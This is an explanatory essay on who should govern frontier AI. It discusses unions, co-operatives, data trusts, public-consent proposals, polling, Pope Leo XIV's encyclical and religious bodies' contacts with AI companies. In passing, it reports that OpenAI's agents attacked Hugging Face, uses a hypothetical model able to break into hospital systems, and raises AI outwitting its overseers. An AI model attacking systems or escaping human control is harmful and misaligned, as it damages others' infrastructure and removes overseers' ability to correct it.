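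Engineers at the frontier companies have far more leverage, because rivals want to hire them. The 1,171 employees who signed the July letter on pacing are not a union, but they could threaten to leave, and their employers would lose a great deal if they did. OpenAI's staff used such a threat in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman. Employees can be a strong check on management, but like management they own shares and fear rivals, and their interests may not match the public's.

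Collective bargaining also leaves out most people. Only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union. A union's first duty is to its members, so a good contract for screenwriters doesn't help a translator who works alone.

### Co-operatives and shared data

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who promotes co-operative technology businesses, would give people control through ownership. Schneider (2026), in *Two popes, two industrial revolutions — and one warning for Big AI*, presents this as a continuation of the co-operatives that *Rerum Novarum* inspired. He gives three examples:

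- Some of the developers of Apertus, the Swiss public model, have set up a consumer co-operative whose users jointly own the interface through which they reach the model.

- Land O'Lakes, a large American farmers' co-operative, offers its members AI tools that give advice based on data the members own together.

- Transkribus, a European program that transcribes historical documents, belongs to the research institutions that train it.

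In each case the people who depend on a tool have a legal say in it. They can replace the managers if the tool serves them badly, rather than having to persuade a company. The examples are good evidence that shared ownership works for specialised tools, where the members' own data matter more than enormous computing power. None of them owns a frontier model, and a co-operative that builds on a company's model has to accept that company's terms.

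People could gain some power over a frontier AI company, without owning it, by pooling their data. Suppose one such company, Calder, wants the records of two million patients to train a medical model. If the patients had pooled their records in a trust, the trust could demand that public hospitals get the model at cost, and refuse access if Calder said no. This works only for data that Calder cannot get elsewhere, so it would not help someone whose blog Calder had already copied from the open web.

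Schneider also wants governments to encourage or even require suitable forms of ownership in high-risk industries such as AI. That would extend the idea beyond niche tools, but a legislature would then be imposing the constraint.

### Public support as a condition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would go furthest in making public consent a requirement. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, launched it on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

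The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, the priest who later answered Peter Thiel. The statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015, presumably the later count.

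The second condition is unusual because the prohibition would stay until the public wanted a superintelligent system, even if every scientist agreed that the system would be safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which describes only the first condition. The statement doesn't bind any company or government, and it doesn't specify whose support counts, how to measure it, or what happens if Americans approve but Indians don't.

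The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll published with the statement, reports interviews with 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In its profiles of the respondents, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted it to go ahead through normal business or as fast as possible, and 16% fell in between.

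The institute's president, Max Tegmark, nevertheless says in its *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who supported the present, unregulated course. But people can oppose that course without opposing a race, and 16% were content with fast or ordinary commercial development, which contradicts the claim.

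### Whom people trust

Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI found similar distrust of the companies. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll from September, 45% of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

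A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that month found that 73% worried the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

Distrust of companies doesn't imply trust in politicians. In the AP-NORC poll from the same month, about eight in ten adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party would handle AI better than the other, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported. In a survey of 2,051 adults, people wanted companies and government to share the responsibility, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*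 (2026).

The Future of Life Institute asked most directly who should decide, polling people on "who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI". International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations were the top three answers, and the companies came fourth. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do, the companies came first. One respondent in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

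The public most favours scientists and regulators as decision-makers, which is closer to Himmelreich's position than to that of supporters of direct participation. Those supporters can reply that choosing to delegate is still a choice, and that Americans who have never seen a citizens' assembly are unlikely to think of one when polled.

### Groups that nobody elected

Campaign groups often speak for the public without having been elected to do so. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK. "We did", he added, referring to the institute's survey of 2,000 Americans. The institute's independence from the AI companies owes a lot to one very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. In February 2026 the institute announced a multimillion-dollar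 campaign for AI regulation.

The industry also pays for civil society. Meta funded its own forum, and in 2025 OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations. A charity that hopes for another grant has a reason to soften its criticism of the companies, as does an evaluator that hopes for another contract.

How a group is funded and selected matters little while it only argues in public. If a campaigner claims that Calder's model can break into hospitals, other people can check the claim, and its truth doesn't depend on who paid for the research. Funding and selection matter a great deal once a group gets a formal vote. Workers could elect, and vote out, the union representative whom Representative Jayapal wants on company boards. But the public interest has no membership list, so an official, a court or a lottery would have to choose its advocate.

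## What Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI argues

Leo XIV leads a Church of roughly 1.4 billion members, but they did not elect him, and he does not claim to speak for them as a union official speaks for workers. In *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), which is about 190 pages long, he addresses governments, parliaments and the executives of the largest AI companies. Within a day, policy and financial circles were reading it as an analysis of tech regulation, according to The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology*. The Jesuit theologian Michael McCarthy was struck by "how little there is about AI as such", according to Boston College's *Pope Leo XIV*. Both reactions make sense, because much of the letter is about work, war and human dignity, and most of the argument about who should guide AI is in paragraphs 67 to 110.

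### Who holds the power

In paragraphs 9 and 104, Leo rejects the idea that AI is a neutral tool, good or bad depending only on how people use it. He writes that technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate, and use it". He therefore wants people to ask "what vision of the human person and society" the makers of an AI system have built into it.

Suppose Calder sells hospitals a model that decides which patients a nurse should see first, and has trained it to shorten the average wait. Even though nobody misuses the model, a confused old man who can't describe his symptoms waits longest, because someone at Calder chose to improve the average and so made a decision about whose needs count.

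Paragraphs 5 and 95 deal with who makes such decisions. In a passage quoted by the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse, Leo writes that large technology and business interests, not governments, control the platforms, data and computing power. These companies set the terms of access and decide what people see.

This is partly a factual claim, and events in 2026 complicate it. A few weeks after Leo published the letter, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. His description is too strong for American decisions about releasing models, but it fits decisions about a model's values much better. It also fits nearly every country without a frontier AI company.

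### Goods meant for everyone

Leo then turns to property and the universal destination of goods, the Catholic teaching that God meant the earth's goods for the whole human race. People may own things privately, but that right is subordinate to this wider purpose. In 1967, Paul VI went as far as writing that the common good sometimes requires expropriating landed estates.

In paragraph 67 Leo adds "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data" to these goods. John Paul II had already made part of this extension in 1991, when he wrote that know-how, technology and skill were becoming a form of property as important as land. Leo goes further on data. He calls it "the product of many contributors", says that nobody should sell it off or entrust it to a select few, and asks people to find ways of managing it as a common good. Risse had reached a similar view without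 theology in a 2023 book. He objects that American law treats data as a private commodity, although many people contribute to it and its uses affect the public.

The principle would let Calder keep owning its model, but it would give Calder duties and give public authorities a reason to enforce them. Those duties are harder to specify. Land is scarce, so nobody else can farm a field that one person owns, but Calder can copy two million patients' records without using them up. The complaint must then be either that Calder shuts people out of the benefits, which cheap access for public hospitals might fix, or that it shares none of the profit, which a tax might fix.

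A third reading is that everyone should be able to download the model. That would be dangerous for a model that can attack hospitals, because Calder could never recall it. Leo's demand that the law regulate data ownership fits any of these readings.

### Who decides what counts as moral

AI developers use "alignment" to mean making a model act as people intend and in keeping with human values. In paragraph 107, Leo writes that calling for alignment is not enough, and that people must also be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to "shared standards of social justice". He adds that making AI more moral does not solve the problem when only a handful of people decide what counts as moral.

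Like Wielinga and Buijsman's case for public participation, this argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if Calder's ethicists chose well. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, an explanation by the newsletter's Catholic chips analyst, applies it to Anthropic, arguing that the company should consult civil society and religious authorities, however slow that is, rather than leave the matter to Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character.

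This raises a difficulty for the Church, because Catholics believe that some moral truths hold whether or not people agree with them. If open discussion led most people to want a chatbot that helps a dying man arrange his suicide, Leo would still think such a chatbot wrong. Paragraph 107 is easiest to defend if read as claiming only that open discussion is necessary, not that whatever people agree on is right. That reading still leaves open who settles a dispute over the "shared standards".

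Risse agrees with Leo that control over a model's values is a political question. He made the same complaint about President Trump's order against "woke AI", which he thinks used the language of neutrality to build one ideology into AI. He wishes Leo had confronted that tactic directly.

### Law, a slower pace and disarmament

Leo concludes that neither abstract ethics nor the market alone will be enough. In paragraph 106, he calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that does its job. He also wants people to take part in decisions and accepts that development may sometimes have to slow down (paragraphs 106 and 108). He wrote this more than three months before Dario Amodei called for a slower pace.

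In paragraph 110, Leo writes that "merely regulating" AI is insufficient and that people must "disarm" it. He means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition that has spread from the military into business and thought, and that drives a race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets. Disarming AI includes "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern", but it does not mean rejecting the technology.

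The payoff table for Calder and Brandt shows how disarming differs from regulating. Under Amodei's law, a company would be punished for speeding up and both would still want to win, but Leo hopes they will want to win less. When getting ahead alone was worth 9, Calder would slow down only if it saw more than an 80% chance that Brandt would too. If getting ahead alone were worth 5, a 45% chance would be enough.

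A pope can only try to persuade people to change what they value, though, and Leo says little about the argument that keeps the race going, which is that if a careful company or country stops, a careless one will win. ChinaTalk notes that he gives the race a single paragraph and names neither the United States nor China. Its analyst had expected more, and suggests that Leo may want a hearing in every country, or may think that a badly directed AI would harm the world no matter who built it. Catholic ethics also doesn't allow a wrong act merely because the results would be better. That is a good answer to a manager who believes that Calder's work is wrong but that Brandt would do it anyway, but not to one who sincerely believes that Calder's participation makes the outcome safer.

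### Subsidiarity, and whom it limits

Pius XI gave the classic statement of subsidiarity in his 1931 encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno*, where he called it an injustice to assign to "a greater and higher association" what smaller ones can do. The word comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help, and the principle also requires the higher body to help smaller ones when they need it. The higher body may take over a task only if it can show that they can't manage it.

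Leo repeats in paragraph 68 that higher authorities should not supplant individuals, families, local communities and intermediary organisations, but should protect their freedom and coordinate their contributions. The website The Libertarian Catholic counts the subsidiarity passages among the letter's "most libertarian moments".

In paragraphs 71 and 72, Leo applies subsidiarity to companies as well as the state, which is the higher body in most discussions of the principle. He argues that the highest level in the digital world is often a large company, because it sets the rules of access, visibility and economic opportunity for everyone below. Under the principle, such companies may not impose those rules "from above in an opaque and unilateral manner", and must direct them to the common good.

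A hospital ward might use Calder's model to prepare the handover between shifts. On the ordinary view of subsidiarity, a health ministry should not write the ward's handover routine, because the nurses know their patients. If Calder changed how the model ranks urgent cases in every hospital without telling anyone, then from the nurses' point of view it would have done what the ministry should not do. On Leo's view, Calder should have explained the change, consulted the hospitals first, and left to the ward any setting that the ward could manage. ChinaTalk reads him as asking for something similar when a company builds a data centre, which is that it consult the town on where and how to build it and on what the town gets in return.

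ITIF, the Washington think tank that disputes the phrase "the new monopolies of AI", objects that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the state. It thinks "private ordering", meaning the arrangements people and firms make among themselves, fits the principle far better than regulation does. It cites Leo's own statement that the state should not absorb the individual or the family, and John Paul II's *Centesimus Annus* (1991), which asks the state to create favourable conditions for free economic activity.

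ITIF is mostly right about the history. Pius XI's wording covers any higher association, but he was mainly worried about a state that had taken on too much. ITIF is much less reliable on what these popes thought of private power. Immediately after the passage it quotes, in paragraph 15, John Paul adds that the state must defend the weakest by limiting the autonomy of those who set working conditions. ITIF also cites Pius XI as praising an economy in which firms enjoy "a certain monopoly privilege", but he was describing state-recognised associations of workers or employers, and he went on to report fears that the state was doing too much in that system. Elsewhere in the encyclical he condemned the "economic dictatorship" of a few and wanted public authority to control it.

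Even so, the passage from John Paul supports ITIF's argument in one respect. He based the state's duty to create good conditions on subsidiarity, but he based the limits on employers on solidarity, the duty to stand by the weak. Leo therefore developed the teaching by using subsidiarity itself against companies, though the Vatican had already said in passing, in its 2004 compendium of social teaching, that monopolies undermine subsidiarity.

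The choice of principle affects what people can ask for. Solidarity would entitle the nurses to protection from Calder, while subsidiarity would entitle them to a part in the decision.

ITIF could make a stronger reply than the one from tradition. A ministry can compel a hospital, but Calder can only offer it a contract, and a hospital that dislikes Calder's methods can buy from Brandt. A company that customers can easily leave isn't a higher authority in the ordinary sense. This argument holds only where rivals offer something different, and it doesn't cover the patients, who never chose Calder. Leo's step therefore depends on how much choice people have.

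A limit on companies also does not show that government should take over from them. Subsidiarity assigns each task to the smallest body able to do it. The ward can decide how a handover note should read, but it cannot test whether Calder's model can break into hospital systems. A national evaluator might be able to, and stopping a botnet that crosses borders would take several countries. This principle supports a high-level regulator that watches for a short list of dangers, and local control over most of the rest. That is closer to a narrow statute than to the sweeping power David Sacks feared when he read the letter.

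### The international level

ITIF calls it "curious" that Leo also wants international regulations and protections for AI, given what he says about higher authorities. One of Leo's reasons is his worry that influence over regulation stays with a few, so national governments may not be reliable. Sacks also fears regulatory capture, but he concludes that there should be less regulation. An international body could be captured too, but spreading authority over several levels gives some protection, since a company would have to win over all of them.

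Leo's other reasons concern war and poor countries. He asks for a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race and for effective human control over decisions to kill. He describes a new colonialism that takes data, including the health records of vulnerable populations, instead of territory. In paragraphs 178 and 179 he discusses the risk that innovation will serve this kind of domination. A country's own laws cannot protect it from a company that it depends on but cannot regulate.

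Leo doesn't ask for a world government, which earlier popes came closer to doing. Pius XII favoured "an effective political world organization", according to ITIF, and in 1963 John XXIII called for a public authority with worldwide reach. The Tablet's *Deus et machina* (2026) sees a change of emphasis in Leo, who imagines new forms of cooperation among international, national and local institutions. His approach differs considerably from the single regulator that Peter Thiel expects the Antichrist to run.

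Part of this had already appeared in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, under Pope Francis. It examined education, health care, work and war, warned against autonomous weapons, and called for regulatory decisions to be made at several levels of society. Spadaro (2026) explains in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary named after the encyclical, that the encyclical differs from the note mainly in scope and authority. The note came from Vatican departments, while an encyclical carries the full weight of a pope's social teaching.

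Leo returned to the subject on 21 August, telling Catholic legislators that they should not hinder innovation "but guide it wisely", a phrase he credited to Francis. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, said that independent oversight can work at local, national and international levels, though he didn't specify which level should do what. He also said that laws should protect users and their privacy, make the use of new technologies transparent, and strengthen democratic institutions. The speech makes it harder to read the encyclical as hostile to new technology.

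### A voice for the Church

Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) described the encyclical as a sign that the Vatican was "aggressively positioning itself" as a central moral authority on technology. That is a fair description of its ambition, but Leo asks for the Church to have a voice in shared discernment, the patient work of judging together what is right. He claims no power to approve models, write their rules or overrule a legislature. His own principles would count against such a claim, because if technical power does not confer a right to govern, moral learning presumably doesn't either. In August he told the legislators that "no single ideology or interest" should dictate the values in AI systems, which must also apply to the Church.

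According to ChinaTalk, people outside the Church listen to the pope because he isn't trying to sell them anything. Three Catholics in four live in the Global South, so he also speaks to, and has some responsibility for, people who have no vote in American elections. He is outside the pressures on an AI company, but he has pressures of his own. Risse finds it striking that the letter never names China, which exports its system of AI surveillance to dozens of governments, and suggests that the Vatican's negotiations over Catholic life there may explain the silence. Leo partly admits that the Church had such pressures in the past when he asks pardon in the letter for its part in slavery.

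### What Leo leaves open

Risse's main criticism is that the letter offers "the architectural vision but not the scaffolding". Leo XIII had backed a particular institution, the trade union. Leo XIV repeats that support and asks for taxes and industrial policies that spread wealth, and for companies and investors to check supply chains for exploited labour. But he doesn't say which bodies should have which powers over the technology itself, or who should hold those bodies to account. He asks for oversight without saying whether an overseer could stop a release, so supporters of the SAFE AI Act and of a much weaker bill could both quote paragraph 106.

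Paragraph 106 calls for law, but more detail would not solve the underlying problem Risse describes. He argues that good governance of AI needs a government that can enforce its rules, has the technology within its reach and is committed to human rights, and he thinks no major jurisdiction meets all three conditions. He gives China as the clearest case of enforcement without rights, and he sees technological power without governance as another basic failure.

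Risse turns to Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, for the missing detail. Sánchez has proposed personal liability for the heads of platforms, identity checks linked to every account and a ban on social media for children under 16. These proposals are specific, but they address social media, and none of them specifies what an authority should do about Calder's model on 1 March.

Risse also argues that the agreement among a pope, a social democrat and a secular philosopher should carry weight. It shows that someone can accept Leo's conclusions about private power without being Catholic. It is weaker evidence that they are true, because all three are responding to the same companies and, to some extent, the same public debate.

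### What the critics say is missing

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has long argued that the effects of technology depend on people's choices, welcomed the letter in an article for Social Europe but argued that Leo did not go far enough on what AI should be designed to do. The industry aims to copy human abilities and automate human tasks. Acemoglu wants machines that do what people can't, which could help a nurse interpret symptoms better or an electrician find faults faster. He doubts that redistribution could make up for automation, because four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top and done little for overall productivity.

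Leo complains that workers have to adapt to the speed of machines when designers could build "machines to work with those who work", a line Acemoglu quotes. But Leo doesn't say which projects a government should fund or a company should drop, whereas Acemoglu proposes antitrust action, public investment in AI that supports workers, and rights over data.

Leo and Acemoglu both want machines that work alongside people, but Leo's reason may hold up better. Acemoglu's case rests partly on the claim that people and AI are good at different things, and he wrote that AI models had yet to show genuine creativity. New results in mathematics have made that statement out of date. If machines come to do almost every task better than people, designing them to work alongside people will no longer be more productive. Leo's reason would still apply, because he thinks that work is a good for the person who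 does it and that financial help can't replace it.

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) calls the letter "woefully dated" and compares parts of it to an AI ethics paper from 2022, concerned with biased algorithms, water use and control of data. Leo does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any mental task, or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. The omission is odd because *Antiqua et Nova* had discussed both AGI and catastrophic risk sixteen months earlier. Leo's answer to lost jobs includes retraining, which Transformer thinks could work for small numbers of people but not for the scale of job loss that AI companies hope to achieve.

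Leo's defenders can say that an encyclical has to last for decades, and that a forecast might become outdated sooner than a principle. His demands for law, independent oversight and, at times, a slower pace apply to a dangerous model whether or not anyone calls it AGI. This is a reasonable defence of paragraphs 106 to 108, but it is a poor defence of the letter's emphasis, because a legislator who took the letter's priorities literally might spend a year on data ownership and never ask what a company does with an unreleased model. Leo could have adjusted the emphasis in his August speech, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, but he mentioned neither that attack nor the loss of control over AI.

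Dean Ball, who accused Leo of casting the Church as a European regulatory advocate, has a deeper complaint about the letter's account of machine intelligence. ChinaTalk reports that he called the account "intellectually flaccid" and "a punt of the highest order" because it does not take seriously systems that already contribute new ideas to mathematics and science. Transformer quotes him as saying that Leo should have considered what people should do "as we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet".

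ChinaTalk replies that Leo did take a position. He holds that AI imitates thought, feeling and love by processing data, and that it has no body, conscience or relationships. Catholics who believe in the human soul have reasons for that view, and it isn't an evasion just because Ball disagrees. At the encyclical's launch, Cardinal Michael Czerny said that whether AI could in some sense be conscious remains open to interpretation.

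This addresses what machines are, but Ball's question was what people should do about being eclipsed. A system without a soul could still outwit its overseers, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later warned that even a well-aligned superintelligence might be beyond human control. Paragraph 110 contains a partial reply. If technical power gives a company no right to govern, greater intelligence gives a machine none either, and people may insist on deciding for themselves even when the machine would decide better. But that only establishes who ought to be in charge. Leo doesn't explain how people could stay in charge of something that understands more than they do.

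## Religious bodies as advisers and critics of AI companies

On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told a gathering of AI researchers at the Vatican that people already know the principles that should guide AI. He said the "most urgent" need was for international institutions to put them into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. He wanted independent oversight that would let people examine and challenge decisions about AI, and remedies for those it harms. He did not name an institution or say whether one should be able to stop the release of an AI system.

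"Machines are tools, not persons," the Pope said, as Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* reported. He thought that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity". He also said that people must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

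The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Religious bodies now have many such contacts with researchers, companies and legislators, but almost all of them amount to advice rather than scrutiny, veto power or ownership.

### Talks, a pledge and a commission

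The Vatican's contacts with the industry go back nearly a decade to the Minerva Dialogues, which brought Church leaders together with executives from firms including Google and LinkedIn, according to the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. The dialogues are advisory, and the executives are not obliged to respond.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020, according to the Apostolic Nunciature in Kuwait's *Rome Call for A.I. Ethics* (2023). The signatories pledged to follow its six principles of transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined in January 2023. Cisco and the Anglican Church had also signed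 by mid-2024, according to Christian Today's *Vatican conference ponders who really holds the power of AI*. In July 2024, leaders of Eastern religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, signed in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose as a reminder of what unchecked technology can do.

It is hard to tell whether the Rome Call changed what its signatories did. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020, which fits the principles, but it acted during protests over police violence and may have done the same without the Call. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, two months after Pope Francis received the signatories, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Critics can cite the pledge when they criticize Microsoft, which makes it slightly stronger than private advice, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether the layoffs broke it.

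In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV approved a commission on AI that joins four Vatican departments and three pontifical academies. Under the Vatican's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026), it must share information about its members' AI projects and about policies for using AI inside the Holy See. At their first meeting, on 17 June, the members discussed a survey of existing projects, guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI, and open dialogue with business, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026). The commission could shape the Vatican's own use of AI but has no power over any company.

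### Other faiths, and a covenant in New York

Some American churches and ministers spoke about AI before AI companies approached them. In a 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, urged its members to shape new technologies early instead of reacting after the damage is done. In its handbook, The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints approves of AI as a useful tool for learning and teaching but says it cannot replace divine inspiration. Both statements are guidance for believers and contain no specific requests to AI companies.

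In May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to President Trump. They supported powerful AI that cures diseases, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and suggested that Trump convene an ethical council, as TIME reported. They also insisted that America must win the AI race, which puts them closer to Trump than to the pope, who wants people to stop thinking of AI as a race. Both ministers had ties to Trump, so they may have been more likely to be heard than most critics. The Future of Life Institute sent the letter to journalists.

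The broadest meeting so far was the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, in New York in spring 2026. The Indian Express reported that people from Anthropic and OpenAI met representatives of the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Sikh Coalition, the Baha'i International Community, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America and the Latter-day Saints, among others. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis also took part. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on extremism and trafficking, ran the meeting and plans others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

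Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a partner in the project, wants it to produce norms that companies will follow. These would be more than advice if the companies kept to them, but the organisers have not proposed anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking them.

### Clergy and Claude's constitution

Anthropic has gone further than its rivals in asking religious people what its models should value. Christopher Olah, the co-founder who spoke at the encyclical's launch, began contacting religious thinkers in autumn 2025. The company said in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that by May it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

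In late March, about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders spent two days with Anthropic discussing topics including how its chatbot Claude should answer grieving people and whether an AI could be a "child of God". The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reported that Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, and Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, left convinced that the company's interest was genuine. Anthropic's other guests included Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi from Israel, and a Latter-day Saint apostle, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026).

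Clergy, including McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official, were also among the outsiders who commented on a draft of the 84-page constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Guests at later meetings received bound copies, and several thought Anthropic had designed the book to look like scripture, according to the Cosmos Institute. Navon said the company wanted feedback on the constitution from different traditions.

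It is unclear how much the clergy changed *Claude's Constitution*. The document discusses Claude's "virtue" and "wisdom", words with a long religious history, but Anthropic writes there that it uses these words because a model trained on human writing will probably reason with human concepts anyway. Anthropic's staff decide which comments to accept.

The guests saw unpublished research, but this fell short of scrutiny because they were there by invitation and had no right to inspect it. Many of them also had to sign agreements not to reveal the research, so if they learned something alarming from it, they could tell Anthropic but not the public.

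Olah and his colleagues also wanted their guests to consider whether AI models might be conscious, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*. Over dinner, Navon noticed that the Anthropic staff were "relating to it like a conscious being". The company may sincerely believe that the question is open, but it was trying to influence the people whose advice it had asked for. The answer also matters commercially, because if people came to see Claude as responsible for its own acts, they might blame Anthropic less for them, which is the danger Leo described in October.

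### Bishops as lobbyists, investors and customers

On 16 September the US bishops' administrative committee met technology companies and set up a task force on AI. About 30 bishops spent two and a half hours with about seven experts from four companies, according to Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). They met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Afterwards more than a dozen bishops went to Capitol Hill to ask for safety rules and laws to protect children online.

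Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, in Silicon Valley, chairs the task force. He says it will keep talking to developers, lobby for legislation, teach bishops how the technology works and report to the Vatican's commission. It has no power to make rules for companies or legislators.

The Pillar expected little from the lobbying in *What's the task for the USCCB's AI task force?* It cited the theologian Charles Camosy, now a consultant to the task force, who had written that federal AI regulation was "almost unimaginable" in the near or medium term. That judgment looks too pessimistic after November's elections and the three proposals now before Congress. The Pillar's other argument, that bishops can do most in the institutions they govern themselves, has held up better.

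Catholic hospitals are the best example of religious bodies that could influence AI companies as customers. They treat more than one in seven American patients each day, according to the Associated Press's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). Suppose American hospitals pay Calder $2 billion a year for its model, and Catholic hospitals account for a seventh of that, about $286 million. If all of them refused to buy a triage model unless nurses could see the reasons for its rankings and overrule them, Calder would have a strong incentive to add those features, and other hospitals might get them too.

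This is a veto over the hospitals' own purchases, the kind any large customer has. It depends on the hospitals acting together, and it wouldn't prevent Calder from selling somebody else a model that can break into hospital systems.

The bishops also invest, and in November they approved guidelines against investing in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". Other Catholic institutions use the same guidelines, so the effect could reach beyond the conference's own money. But the phrase is vague enough to cover every frontier company or none, and other investors usually buy the shares that religious investors refuse.

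Religious bodies that keep their shares can instead press a company through shareholder resolutions. In 2019 the Sisters of St Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York, sponsored a resolution asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition software to governments unless its board found no risk to civil rights. About 2% of the votes supported it. The order had little power over Amazon as a shareholder, and it would have even less at Anthropic, because the founders can outvote the other shareholders.

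The Vatican, the US bishops, the covenant's organisers and the two evangelical ministers want religious people to be heard, but none of them has asked for a religious body to have binding power over an AI company. Several of them want governments to have that power.

### Why listen to religious bodies

Cantú told his fellow bishops that the Church has something Silicon Valley "cannot engineer", more than 2,000 years of thought about human beings and the common good. A tradition can repeat a mistake for centuries, so its age alone proves little. A better argument is that religious traditions have long experience of dealing with cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, a problem AI developers now face.

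When electric light arrived, rabbis had to decide whether Jews could switch on a bulb on the Sabbath, when Jewish law forbids lighting a fire. They compared the glowing filament with older cases, gave written reasons, and criticised one another's answers. Islamic jurists and Catholic moral theologians have their own versions of this practice. Chatbots are also used in situations their makers did not foresee, and people who have spent years arguing from case to case may notice where a chatbot's reasoning goes wrong.

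Religious bodies also have members in nearly every country, including many that will buy AI but never build it, so they reach people whom American elections and company boards leave out. Congregations outlast citizens' assemblies, so they can ask a company a year later whether it did what it promised.

Religious bodies also have a direct interest in how chatbots answer questions about religion. *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*, in The Indian Express, repeats a figure from The Economist that about 5% of the conversations in one analysis of millions of published chatbot exchanges were religious queries. A Sikh or Muslim scholar is much more likely than an engineer to notice when a chatbot says something false about their faith.

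The third argument is that religious bodies are independent of the AI industry. "We have nothing to gain from AI," Cantú said in Gina Christian's *'We all have a voice' on AI*, adding that politicians have donors to please. The claim to have nothing to gain is mostly fair, because no diocese depends on the next model's release the way a frontier company does, but it is a little too strong. Bishops may own AI shares, since their conference has to write guidelines on them, and Catholic hospitals could save money by automating work.

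### Whose religion

Gerson said after the New York meeting that religious communities "see priorities differently", but they also disagree about what is permissible. Catholic teaching rejects in vitro fertilisation, most rabbis permit it, and most Sunni scholars permit it only if a married couple uses its own sperm and eggs. A chatbot advising a couple about the procedure therefore cannot follow all three positions.

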